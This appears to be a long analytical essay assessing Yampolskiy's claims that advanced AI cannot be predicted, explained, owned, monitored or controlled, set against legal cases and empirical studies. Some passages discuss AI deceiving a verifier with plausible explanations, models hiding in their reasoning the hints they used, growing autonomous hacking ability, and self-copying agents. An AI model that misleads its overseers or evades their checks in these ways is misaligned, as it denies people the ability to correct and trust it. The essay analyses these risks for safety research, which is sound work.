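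Predicting the outcome is reassuring only if the system can't do harm on the way to it. A passenger may be certain that a self-driving car will reach the hospital as fast as possible and still worry that it will hit pedestrians. Yampolskiy also writes that most of the paths to a desirable state are unsafe. But people can sometimes restrict the path without predicting it. Chess software refuses illegal moves, so a player who can't predict her opponent's moves still knows that none of them will take a rook diagonally. The proof doesn't support Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", because something can be unpredictable and still harmless, like the throw of a die.

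### When two rational players try to predict each other

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves a theorem about unpredictability that doesn't require either side to be smarter than the other. It starts from a game in which players A and B each show heads or tails once a day. A wins if the coins match; otherwise B wins. If the loser pays a dollar, both players should choose at random with equal probability, and each can predict that the other will do so. "Predict" here means getting the probabilities of heads and tails right, not knowing which one the other player will show.

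Foster and Young then replace the dollar with treats. Depending on how the coins fall, the loser buys the winner an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a Coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows her own tastes but not the other's.

Suppose A predicts that B will show tails. A wants to match, so she shows tails for certain. If B is a good predictor, she foresees this and shows heads, because she wants to mismatch, and A's prediction is wrong. One player's prediction fails in this way whenever both choose with certainty, so they can both predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same to her.

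Suppose B expects A to show heads with probability 0.127. Showing tails then wins her a Coke with probability 0.127, and showing heads wins her chips with probability 0.873. If we ignore the cost of any treats she has to buy, she is indifferent between the two only if she values the chips at exactly 127/873 of the Coke. On any given day the game has only finitely many possible histories, so only finitely many ratios would make her indifferent. If people's tastes vary continuously, the chance that hers match one of these ratios is zero.

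This argument works for players who care only about today's treat. The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, and it has these conditions:

- The underlying game has two players, a finite number of actions, and payoffs that sum to zero. In every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other), both players use all their actions with some probability.
- Before play begins, small random amounts change the payoffs, and each player sees only her own.
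- Both players optimise perfectly, value the future less than the present, and learn about each other only from observed actions.

If the random amounts are small enough, for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. According to the abstract of Foster and Young's published version, predicted probabilities differ substantially from the real ones "a positive fraction of the time".

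Changing the conditions can make prediction possible. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. Foster and Young agree with an earlier critic, John Nachbar, that this condition may be very hard to satisfy in games like theirs. They also say that an outside observer may find regularities in the players' average behaviour.

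Applying the theorem to AI requires assuming that a system and its overseers are in a contest of this kind and that the overseers learn about the system only by watching what it does. Developers who can read its reward function or run copies of it have information that the players in the theorem lack. The theorem also doesn't favour the AI system, which may be the player that fails to predict. A player who can't predict her opponent can still defend herself. In matching pennies, someone who tosses a fair coin every day can expect a nearly even result whatever her opponent does. Foster and Young use this fact in their proof. Overseers can use the same defence by choosing at random which of a system's actions to inspect.

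### Accurate and comprehensible explanations

Unexplainability is the claim that nobody can explain certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates it with a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about the applicant. A list of all hundred facts and all the network's weights would be accurate but useless. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts would be easy to read but would leave out 98 others that contributed to the decision.

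He then argues more generally that a useful explanation has to be shorter than the complete model while keeping everything relevant to the decision, so explaining is a kind of lossless compression. No method can shorten every sequence without losing information, because there are 2ᴺ sequences of *N* bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones. This is correct, but it applies to all sequences taken together, and most of those have no pattern. It doesn't show that a trained network's decisions are among the sequences that can't be shortened.

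A simpler bank might give 60 points for a steady income and half a point for each of 80 minor criteria, and lend to anyone with at least 70 points. An applicant without a steady income can't get more than 40, so "you have no steady income" is a short and completely accurate reason for refusing him. A second applicant has a steady income and meets 19 of the minor criteria, which gives her 69½ points. A list of facts about her that guarantees a refusal has to include all 61 minor criteria she fails, because someone with a steady income who failed only 60 would get the loan.

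Yet "you met 19 of the minor criteria and needed 20" is also completely accurate, and anyone can understand it. It works because the minor criteria all count equally. If each had a different weight, there might be no short, exact explanation for her refusal. Whether a decision has such an explanation therefore depends on the rule's structure and on the case, and the counting argument can't determine either.

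Yampolskiy advises against restricting an AI system to decisions it can explain, because the system would then not always make the best decision. The loss in performance depends on the task. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for data with meaningful features, such as a loan application, simple models often perform about as well as opaque ones. For open-ended conversation, no simple model performs nearly as well as a large language model.

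### Is an explanation a proof?

Yampolskiy's other argument for unexplainability treats an ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision is correct. For example, a chess program could explain why it gave up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. He then matches decisions with conjectures about the natural numbers, and explanations with proofs of those conjectures. By Gödel's theorem, some true conjectures have no proof, so some decisions have no explanation.

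He adds that he isn't claiming this matching would preserve the meaning of the decisions. That is a serious concession, because people want an explanation to convey that meaning.

The argument also conflates two questions about decisions. One is what caused the system to decide as it did. For a program that has produced an output, the step-by-step record of the computation is always a complete answer. The record may be far too long to read, but Gödel's theorem does not rule it out, because the formal systems that the theorem covers can prove every true statement that a given program produces a given output.

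The other question is whether the decision was right. Unprovable truths could matter here in principle, but people seldom ask for a proof. A doctor can explain why she prescribed an antibiotic without proving it was the best possible treatment.

Brcic and Yampolskiy raise similar objections in their survey. They mark unexplainability as unproven because the argument for it assumes that an explanation is a proof. They add that the argument doesn't specify what to measure accuracy against or cover whether an explanation is truthful when information is incomplete.

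### What humans can't understand

Incomprehensibility is the claim that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation. It overlaps with unexplainability. The survey marks Yampolskiy's argument for this claim as unproven too, and notes that he defines understanding only vaguely, as checking a proof.

One of his arguments is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some possible minds have many more, so, by the pigeonhole principle, people can't fully understand those minds. The principle does show that we can't match each state of the larger mind with a different state of our own, but understanding doesn't need such a match. For example, a mileage counter with enough dials has more states than any human brain, yet anyone who understands how a six-dial counter works also understands the larger one.

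In his paper on controllability, Yampolskiy also suggests measuring an algorithm's complexity by the least intelligence anyone needs to design or understand it. In the earlier paper, he predicts that people won't understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever tested so high. But IQ scores rank people against one another and don't measure how hard a concept is. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, which no test could measure. The underlying argument is informal, but it is fairly good without the number. Dogs can't understand calculus, and human understanding may have limits too.

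Unsurveyability, a related entry, is the claim that some proofs are too long for anyone to read and check. The survey marks it as unproven, but examples exist. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a computer proof that took up about 200 terabytes. No person could read it all, but a computer can check it, so people can know that the theorem is true without seeing why. As with proof-carrying code, an overseer could accept a computer-checked proof that a system is safe without learning anything about how the system works.

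The other entry, k-incomprehensibility, comes from a 1998 paper by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, who define a measure of how hard it is to find a good explanation for a string of symbols. The survey's table lists it as "just definitions", and a definition can't be proved or refuted. Somebody could use the measure to prove an impossibility result by showing that an important class of AI decisions scores too high for people to understand.

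### A theorem about comprehension

The survey has a second row for incomprehensibility, marked Y, for a theorem that Arthur Charlesworth published in 2006. Charlesworth (2014) explains it for AI researchers in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*. The theorem concerns an agent A, which may be a person, a machine or a group, and a program S that tries to answer halting questions and may get many of them wrong. If A can correctly deduce certain facts about the correctness of S, then A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's ability to solve halting problems.

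The proof adapts the construction behind the halting problem to a program S′, which does the opposite of whatever S answers about it and runs forever if S never answers. So S can't give the right answer about S′. But by assumption, A can prove whether S makes a mistake here, and what S answers if it does answer. If S makes a mistake, the opposite of its answer is correct. If S makes no mistake, it never answers, so S′ runs forever. Either way, A can solve a problem that S can't.

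By the theorem's contrapositive, if a superintelligence correctly answers every halting question that people can answer, then people can't deduce all the required facts about it. If they could, they would know of a question on which they beat it. The same reasoning applies to an agent studying a program that matches its own abilities, because the agent can't beat that program on any question.

This is a precise version of incomprehensibility, with a proof. The proof assumes that A's deductions about S are correct, but not that A is infallible. To connect deduction to understanding, Charlesworth adds an assumption named Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. It states that fully understanding something in the physical world requires, among other things, the ability to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it.

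The word "fully" matters because Charlesworth's conditions cover S's answers about every possible program, while the proof needs only one of them, the contrived program S′. People could fail on that case and still understand almost everything S does. For the same reason, Yampolskiy goes too far when he infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself. Such a system might be unable to deduce every fact about its own correctness but still be able to explain why it refused a particular loan.

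### Explaining a decision to someone who can veto it

Brcic and Yampolskiy also add new results, which they label proof sketches. One, "unfairness of explainability", involves a decision maker, an explainer, and a verifier who can veto the decision. They write that the only perfectly correct explanation is the entire computation behind the decision. The verifier can't follow that, so the explainer has to simplify, and many simplified explanations fit the same decision. A dishonest decision maker gains whenever the verifier accepts a harmful decision because of a harmless-sounding explanation.

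The first of the theorem's two parts is that without the full computation, or something equivalent, the verifier can't tell which of the fitting explanations is right. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone from one district, and all of them happen to have small savings. "Your savings are too small" fits every refusal so far, and a verifier who can only read the records can't refute it. But if the bank lets her resubmit an application with only the address changed, she can test whether the address affects the decision. In the proof, the verifier's problem arises "without some further assumptions", and being able to run tests is one way to escape it.

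According to the second part of the theorem, the decision maker gains more from deception as its understanding of the explainer and verifier improves. Better information can't hurt a decision maker that uses it perfectly, but it may not help either. If the verifier vetoes every decision above a certain level of risk, however good the explanation, the decision maker may have nothing to gain from deception. The correct claim is therefore that the gain doesn't fall as understanding improves. The theorem also doesn't define "consistent" or "malign" exactly, so "proof sketch" is a fair label.

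The concern behind the theorem is realistic. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models test questions with a hint about the answer and had them write out their reasoning before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers could tell that the models had used the hints because they had also asked the same questions without them. The experiment shows that a plausible explanation can omit what changed the answer, and that a simple test can reveal the omission, though it doesn't show that the models meant to mislead anyone.

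### Can a process be aware of itself?

According to the survey's result on limited self-awareness, every agent has internal processes of which it is unaware. Brcic and Yampolskiy define being aware of something as observing it and having a model that predicts it. Their six assumptions include that computing resources are limited, that every process uses some minimum amount of them, and that there is a limit to how long awareness can lag behind a process.

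The main step is to show that no process can be aware of itself. If one were, the awareness would be part of the process, so the process would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on without end, which finite resources can't support. The agent is therefore unaware of any process that no other process is aware of. If there is no such process, Brcic and Yampolskiy treat a group of processes linked by awareness as one larger process, which can't be aware of itself either.

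This resembles an old argument that no program can contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to contain a description of the description. That argument is wrong. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 implies that a finite program can obtain its own complete text and use it in any computation. The trick even works in English:

`Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"`

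Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the whole instruction. The quoted text appears only once and the writer uses it twice, so this doesn't lead to an infinite chain.

The recursion theorem shows that self-reference by itself doesn't require infinite resources, so the proof needs a reason why awareness would. The theorem doesn't refute the survey's claim outright, because a program's text is different from what the program is doing at the moment, and awareness, as the survey defines it, requires observation and prediction. Whether awareness requires infinite resources depends on how complete it has to be. A computer's task manager, for example, lists how much memory each running program uses, including itself. The figure for its own memory already includes the memory it uses to keep the list, so it doesn't need another entry for that.

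The regress is a real obstacle if awareness has to include a separate record of every step. Suppose recording a step takes one more step. A program that has taken 1,000 steps, 100 of them on other work, can have recorded at most 900, and it falls further behind the more other work it does. It could catch up by summarising several steps in one record, but it would lose detail. So such an agent can't keep a complete record of its steps while doing anything else, though this limit isn't very worrying.

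Researchers can measure partial self-awareness. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported experiments in which he added the pattern for a concept to a language model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time.

### What researchers can explain about real models

The catalogued results concern whether a complete explanation is possible, but researchers in interpretability, who study how networks produce their answers, accept partial ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They replaced parts of the network with a substitute made of more interpretable units and traced which units influenced which others for a given prompt. They then tested this account by suppressing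 or strengthening the corresponding patterns in the original network and checking whether its answers changed as expected.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the sum of 36 and 59. It used two paths at once. One estimated how large the answer should be, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

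The model's explanation was perfect as a proof that the answer was correct, but false as an account of how the model reached it. The researchers' account explained that process better, although it was simplified and incomplete, and it is easy to understand.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Even in those cases, it captured only part of what the network was doing. In its summary of the work, Anthropic adds that a person could need several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, while an AI agent may process millions of words during a task.

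Those limits matter more for some purposes than for others. A partial explanation may be enough to find out why a model keeps making a certain mistake, because developers know which mistake they are looking for and can check whether their fix works. It is much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden aim, since the aim might be in the unexplained part.

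## Unownability and unmonitorability: cases built from obstacles and examples

Unownability and unmonitorability are the two entries missing from Brcic and Yampolskiy's table. Yampolskiy supports each with obstacles and examples, and some of the obstacles are other entries in the catalogues. Neither argument takes the form of a proof, unlike the arguments that nobody can predict or explain an advanced AI system.

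### The case against ownership

Yampolskiy, in *Unownability of AI*, is concerned with responsibility. He wants developers to answer for their systems' failures, and he thinks this requires a way to prove who owns a system. He finds a weakness in each of four proposals:

- A developer can train a watermark into a model, for example odd answers to a few secret queries, and later show that a suspected copy gives the same answers. But there are techniques for removing watermarks.
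- She can keep a record of the training, including the order of the data and the weights at intermediate stages. But a thief can train the model further and create later stages that she has no record of.
- She can show that the model learned from her data. But many datasets overlap, and anyone can use Wikipedia.
- She can solve puzzles that only a very capable AI could solve. This proves that she has access to such a system, but not to which one.

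These are problems of evidence, and a person can own a bicycle without being able to prove it. Yampolskiy also sets a high standard of proof, concluding that it is difficult or impossible to establish ownership "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard for a criminal conviction. In civil disputes over property, English and American courts generally ask only whose claim is more likely to be true.

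Imperfect evidence can meet that test. Suppose that a developer has planted 20 unusual answers in a model, and that an unrelated model would give each of them by chance one time in ten, independently of the others. A thief removes half of them. The chance that an unrelated model would match ten or more is about one in 140,000, so the remaining half is still good evidence. If the thief removes all 20, the developer needs some other proof.

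Yampolskiy then lists obstacles to ownership itself:

| Obstacle | Why he thinks it stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Nobody has a natural right to own an outcome that nobody can foresee |
| Unexplainability | The designer can't explain the system's internal workings |
| Uncontrollability | An owner must show control, and nobody can control AI at or above human level |
| Theft | A useful model leaks information, so others can copy it |
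| Self-modification | A system that keeps changing is no longer the one somebody built |
| Obfuscation | A thief can disguise the code so that nobody recognises it |
| AI rights | If AI systems gain a right to freedom, owning one would be a type of slavery |

The claimed obstacles to ownership include unpredictability, unexplainability and uncontrollability, which come from other entries in the catalogue. They are no better supported here than in those entries, and they count against ownership only if an owner has to foresee, explain or control what she owns.

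### Owning what nobody controls

Yampolskiy cites a handbook on intangible assets for the premise that an owner must have control. The premise is wrong as a general rule about property. People own horses they can't always control, and shares in companies whose decisions they can neither foresee nor direct. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives older examples. A landowner owns the minerals and caves under her land, and the soil that a river gradually adds to it.

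Control does matter for some kinds of property. A hunter acquires a wild elk by bringing it under his control, and he loses ownership if it escapes and stays free for too long. The control he needs is custody, which doesn't require him to predict what the elk will do. Yampolskiy argues that nobody controls an advanced AI's behaviour, goals or internal states, but a developer who keeps a network on her own locked servers has custody of it even if every answer surprises her.

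Fagan considers what happens when an AI system creates another one without being told to. In his example, a company called Parent, Inc. tells its system, Orphan AI, to make a profit. Orphan AI founds its own company and sells medical software based on inventions it never reported to Parent. Fagan assumes a change in American law, which currently requires people to run companies. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns such systems. Fagan would give them to Parent under the doctrine of accession, by which a newborn calf belongs to the owner of the cow. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since a calf needs its mother and the new system doesn't need Parent. His main reason is that Parent would invest less in Orphan AI if it couldn't keep the results.

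Fagan's harder case is a system that nobody can trace to a creator, perhaps because the creator wants to avoid taxes. If the system sits on servers that only one firm can use, he would assign it to that firm. If it is in a public cloud, he would assign it to the first person who gains access to the decrypted code and takes custody, and he would add a bounty if capturing the system costs more than it is worth.

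These proposals are not settled law, and the rule for the cloud works only if somebody can take custody. Under that rule, a superintelligence that evaded every attempt at capture would have no owner, so Yampolskiy's premise about control holds in this case. A legislature could still declare the builder its owner, but legal title would be of little practical use.

### What current law protects

When people say that a company owns its model, they may mean that it owns the computers, that it can stop others from using the weights, or that it has rights in whatever the model produces, and the law treats these differently.

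In the United States, copyright is unlikely to cover a model's weights, because training generates them and no human writes them. Patents are also unlikely to cover them, because they are bare numbers. Chambers' legal guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* reports that no American court had squarely recognised copyright in weights by the middle of 2026. The European Union has a separate right in databases, but it requires a systematic or methodical arrangement, which may be hard to find in a file of weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* explains that a simple search can find any number in the file, but the number will mean nothing to a human reader.

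Developers therefore rely mainly on contracts and trade secrets. Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), from a French law firm, recommends copyright for the code, patents for some technical applications and secrecy for the weights.

AI outputs have even less protection. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture that his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. The US Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author, and a federal appeals court agreed. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Court could still take up the question in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

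Yampolskiy's premise is better supported for AI outputs than for the systems themselves. The US Copyright Office holds that even a detailed prompt doesn't give a user enough control over the result to make her its author. But this rule applies only in the US, and British law treats computer-generated works as having an author.

Yampolskiy also cites a South African patent as evidence that an AI system may own what it invents. That patent named another of Thaler's systems as the inventor and Thaler as the owner.

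AI rights would be an obstacle to ownership only if the law changed. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues against making current systems legal persons, partly because developers can copy, merge and delete them. If two systems merge, it is unclear whose obligations survive. Legal personhood wouldn't by itself rule out ownership, since companies are legal persons and have owners. Yampolskiy's comparison with slavery needs the stronger premise that some AI systems have a moral claim to freedom.

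### Keeping others out

Theft is a more serious obstacle, because the legal protection of weights depends heavily on secrecy. Unlike a stolen bicycle, which still belongs to its owner, stolen information stops being a trade secret once it is generally known. Trade secret law also does not protect against a rival who develops the same thing independently or reverse-engineers it.

Yampolskiy argues that a useful model always leaks information, so nobody can prevent others from stealing it. This is correct for a very simple model. If a bank's score is a weighted sum of three facts plus a constant, anyone who sees the exact scores of four well-chosen applications can calculate the three weights and the constant. A large language model has many billions of weights, so rivals usually imitate it instead. In distillation, they train their own model on its answers.

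Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes one such set of allegations, in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract the abilities of its model Claude. If the allegations are true, keeping competitors out is very hard. But a good imitation evidently takes a great many answers, and Anthropic counted them. Even if every answer leaks something, it doesn't follow that a developer can never notice the copying in time to limit it.

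Self-modification and obfuscation make a stolen model harder to identify, much as new paint and a missing serial number do for a stolen car. A model that keeps learning is harder still to identify, but an owner who saves dated copies can show how it changed while she had it.

### Who answers for harm

Yampolskiy wanted to establish ownership so that somebody would be responsible when an AI system fails, but the law can assign responsibility without deciding who owns the system. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rule, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Baker Botts, doesn't mention owners. According to Chambers, American intellectual property law similarly attributes an AI agent's acts to the people who deploy and operate it and who set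 its objectives, tools and permissions.

Unpredictability can still affect the outcome of a case. The California rule lets defendants offer evidence about foreseeability, so a developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular kind of harm. A legislature could rule out this argument by making developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took all reasonable care. Fagan mentions this option for Parent, Inc. The victim would still have to find out who built or deployed the system, so an untraceable system is a problem for liability as well as ownership.

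### What a theorem about ownership would need

A formal version of unownability would have to say which right it concerns, what kind of control that right requires, and why nobody can have this control over any system in some defined class. Mathematics alone can't establish the claim, because the law determines what a right requires and a legislature can change the law. Yampolskiy seems to recognise this, since he ends by leaving each jurisdiction to interpret its own laws.

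A claim about evidence would be easier to formalise. One could try to prove, for example, that a thief can remove any watermark from a model without making the model much worse. In 2023 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for watermarks in generated text and pictures, assuming that the attacker can judge an output's quality and can make small random changes that usually preserve it. Such a theorem about models would show that one method of proving ownership can always fail, though an owner might have others.

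The argument for unownability is so far informal. It reasonably supports the claim that owners will find it hard to exclude others and to identify stolen models, but only weakly supports the claim that nobody can own an advanced AI system.

### Monitoring as forecasting

In *On Monitorability of AI* (*AI and Ethics*, 2024), Yampolskiy argues that people can't monitor advanced AI systems well enough to predict certain capabilities before they appear. His reasons are that the systems are intricate, human understanding is limited, and some abilities emerge unexpectedly.

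Yampolskiy's argument about unmonitorability concerns forecasting what future AI models will be able to do. "Monitoring" usually means watching a running system for signs of trouble, which developers report is useful but becoming less reliable. The argument also differs from his argument about unpredictability, which concerns single decisions. Someone could know exactly which tasks next year's model will be able to do without being able to predict how it will do any of them.

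### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Much of the evidence that capabilities are hard to foresee comes from a dispute in 2022 and 2023. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost nothing right, and scores rose sharply at that size.

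Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the way of scoring often creates the jump. Suppose that a model has to give a ten-digit answer, and that it gets each digit right or wrong independently:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who counts only perfect answers will see almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise, even while the number of correct digits increases steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the improvement was smooth.

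This weakens the claim that abilities emerge unpredictably, but the jumps still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a cyberattack may fail if one step in ten fails. A forecaster also has to know in advance which finer measure to follow, and that may become clear only after the ability has appeared.

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI accurately predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But on another task, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend.

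A model can also have an ability before anyone finds it. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic word problems from about 18% to 79% by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. A test result therefore shows what a model can do with a particular prompt and budget, but the model may be capable of more.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

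In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how fast the models' hacking skills are growing. Its researchers estimate how long each of a set of hacking tasks would take a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. They fit an exponential curve to the best models' results over time.

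In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The length multiplies by about 2.8 in a year at the slower rate and by 5.9 at the faster one. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

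AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, so strictly speaking no forecast failed. But anyone who planned around the curve would have expected these abilities later than they came. The February estimate had looked stable, since leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but a curve that fits past results well can still be a poor guide to the next model.

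The new models also came close to the limit of what the tests can measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though the researchers limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, success rates are so high that the researchers can't calculate a time horizon.

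In a separate test on simulated company networks, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at an attack that no model had completed before. AISI notes that a new version of the same model can be notably more capable. Developers who test one version before release can't assume the result will hold for the next.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking skills increasingly arise as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and autonomy. This partly supports Yampolskiy, because it means developers can't predict a model's abilities from a list of what they trained it for. But it may also help forecasters, who can measure those general improvements. AISI's pre-Mythos estimate of 4.7 months is close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's results on software tasks.

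Long-range forecasts of AI progress have sometimes done much worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Its superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, said 2.3% on average, and its experts said 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025.

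The forecasters knew which ability to think about, though, and were wrong about when it would arrive. Abilities that nobody had thought to ask about would better support Yampolskiy's claim, but they are hard to count because a forecasting tournament can score only the questions it includes.

### What a theorem about forecasting would need

A formal version of unmonitorability would have to define a capability, for example as a success rate on a given set of tasks with a given budget. It would also have to state how far ahead the forecast must come, how often it may be wrong, and what resources the forecaster has. The resources are crucial because a forecaster with enough computing power could repeat the training run on an isolated computer and test the result. She might still miss an ability that needs the right prompt, but she would have a good idea of what the developer was about to get.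 The interesting claim is therefore that some capabilities cannot be predicted with much less computation than the training itself requires.

Results of this type exist for arbitrary programs. Pérez-Acle's work on rulebooks illustrated that finding out what a program does in its first trillion steps may take about a trillion steps. Nobody has proved anything similar for the training of neural networks, and OpenAI's successful prediction about GPT-4 shows that shortcuts sometimes exist.

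The phrase "some capabilities" is ambiguous too. It could mean that every forecasting method misses at least one capability. That is plausible and resembles the halting problem, but a second method might catch what the first one missed. It could also mean that there are capabilities that every method misses, which is a much stronger claim. Past surprises don't prove either version, because they show only that particular people failed to foresee particular capabilities.

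Unmonitorability is therefore an informal argument too, though somebody could use definitions like these to turn it into a conjecture. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the narrower worry that developers who rely on past trends to decide when to start testing for a dangerous ability may start too late.

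## Uncontrollability: the direct argument, the off switch and the argument from the whole list

Many of the other entries matter mainly because Yampolskiy bases an argument for uncontrollability on them. He argues that if people can't predict, explain or verify what an advanced AI system does, they can't control it. He also has a more direct argument for uncontrollability, which doesn't depend on the other entries. Brcic and Yampolskiy's table marks it as proved but not rigorous, "under degenerate conditions".

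### An order to disobey

Yampolskiy tries to show that none of his four kinds of control allows both complete control and complete safety. The part of his argument that looks most like a proof concerns explicit control, or literal obedience, and uses the same paradox as Haider's essay. An AI given the order "Disobey!" violates it whether it obeys or disobeys, so the AI is not under explicit control.

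He takes the idea from the liar paradox and Gödel's unprovable sentence. He contrasts it with the order to draw a four-sided triangle, which a system merely can't fulfil.

The paradox arises only if the order refers to itself. If a passenger says "Stop the car" and then "Disobey that", the car can obey the second order by driving on. An order that refers to itself does show that no system can obey every order somebody might put into words, but the triangle example shows this just as well, and so would "stop" and "don't stop" given at the same moment.

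It is less clear that anything bad follows. A calculator displays an error message when somebody tries to divide by zero, and nobody concludes that it is out of control. Developers could make an AI system respond to contradictory orders in the same way. The system would still fail the definition of explicit control, though its owner could start and stop it whenever she liked. The survey's definition of control avoids the problem because it requires only that the controller can bring about the states it wants, and "Disobey!" doesn't specify any state of the world.

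Brcic and Yampolskiy notice that the proof covers too much, since it applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even to a person's attempt to control herself. A sergeant who orders a recruit to disobey hasn't lost command of the platoon. Brcic and Yampolskiy call the result counter-intuitive and conclude that explicit control needs a better formal definition.

### The other kinds of control

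The paradox depends on a system that must carry out every order literally. A car under implicit control applies common sense to its orders, so it could treat "Disobey!" as a slip of the tongue. Under aligned control it would try to infer what the passenger hoped for, and under delegated control it wouldn't wait for orders at all. The survey therefore calls for more research on these three kinds of control. Yampolskiy rejects them, but for informal reasons separate from the paradox.

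Half of Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is true by definition, since a system that decides everything for people leaves them without control. To show that such a system would also be unsafe, he considers Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people might have values very different from ours, and might even prefer humanity to die out. This is a good objection, but he also claims that any superintelligent adviser would need values different from ours to be very useful. That doesn't follow. A doctor and her patient can both want the patient to recover, and the doctor's advice is useful because she knows more medicine.

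Yampolskiy treats implicit and aligned control as intermediate points, where people trade some safety for some control and are guaranteed neither. But his own example of a car on a highway suggests that people don't always have to trade one for the other. A car that pulls over to the shoulder is safer than one that stops in the middle of the road, and it probably also does more of what the passenger wanted. Other cases may involve a real trade-off, such as when the passenger has a good reason to stop exactly where she is. Proving that the trade-off is unavoidable would require measures of control and safety, and he gives neither. He also concedes that a system at some middle point could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk".

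Yampolskiy presents malicious users as a further dilemma. He argues that if an AI refuses to obey them, everybody else loses control of it too, and if it obeys them, it is dangerous. But a system can obey some people and not others, just as a bank lets only authorized people use an account. The difficulty is then to choose whom the system should obey and keep everybody else out. Yampolskiy is right that the people in charge may be careless or malevolent, and no design for an AI system can settle who they should be.

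### Copies that compete

The survey's "misaligned embodiment" theorem, which its table marks as a proof sketch, is about whether one AI system can control another. Suppose an agent moves itself to a new computer and, by mistake, nobody deletes the original, so two copies run the same code. Brcic and Yampolskiy call an agent self-interested if all the information that determines its reward comes from its own body. They argue that if such an agent is copied and both copies want the same scarce resource, neither can perfectly control the other.

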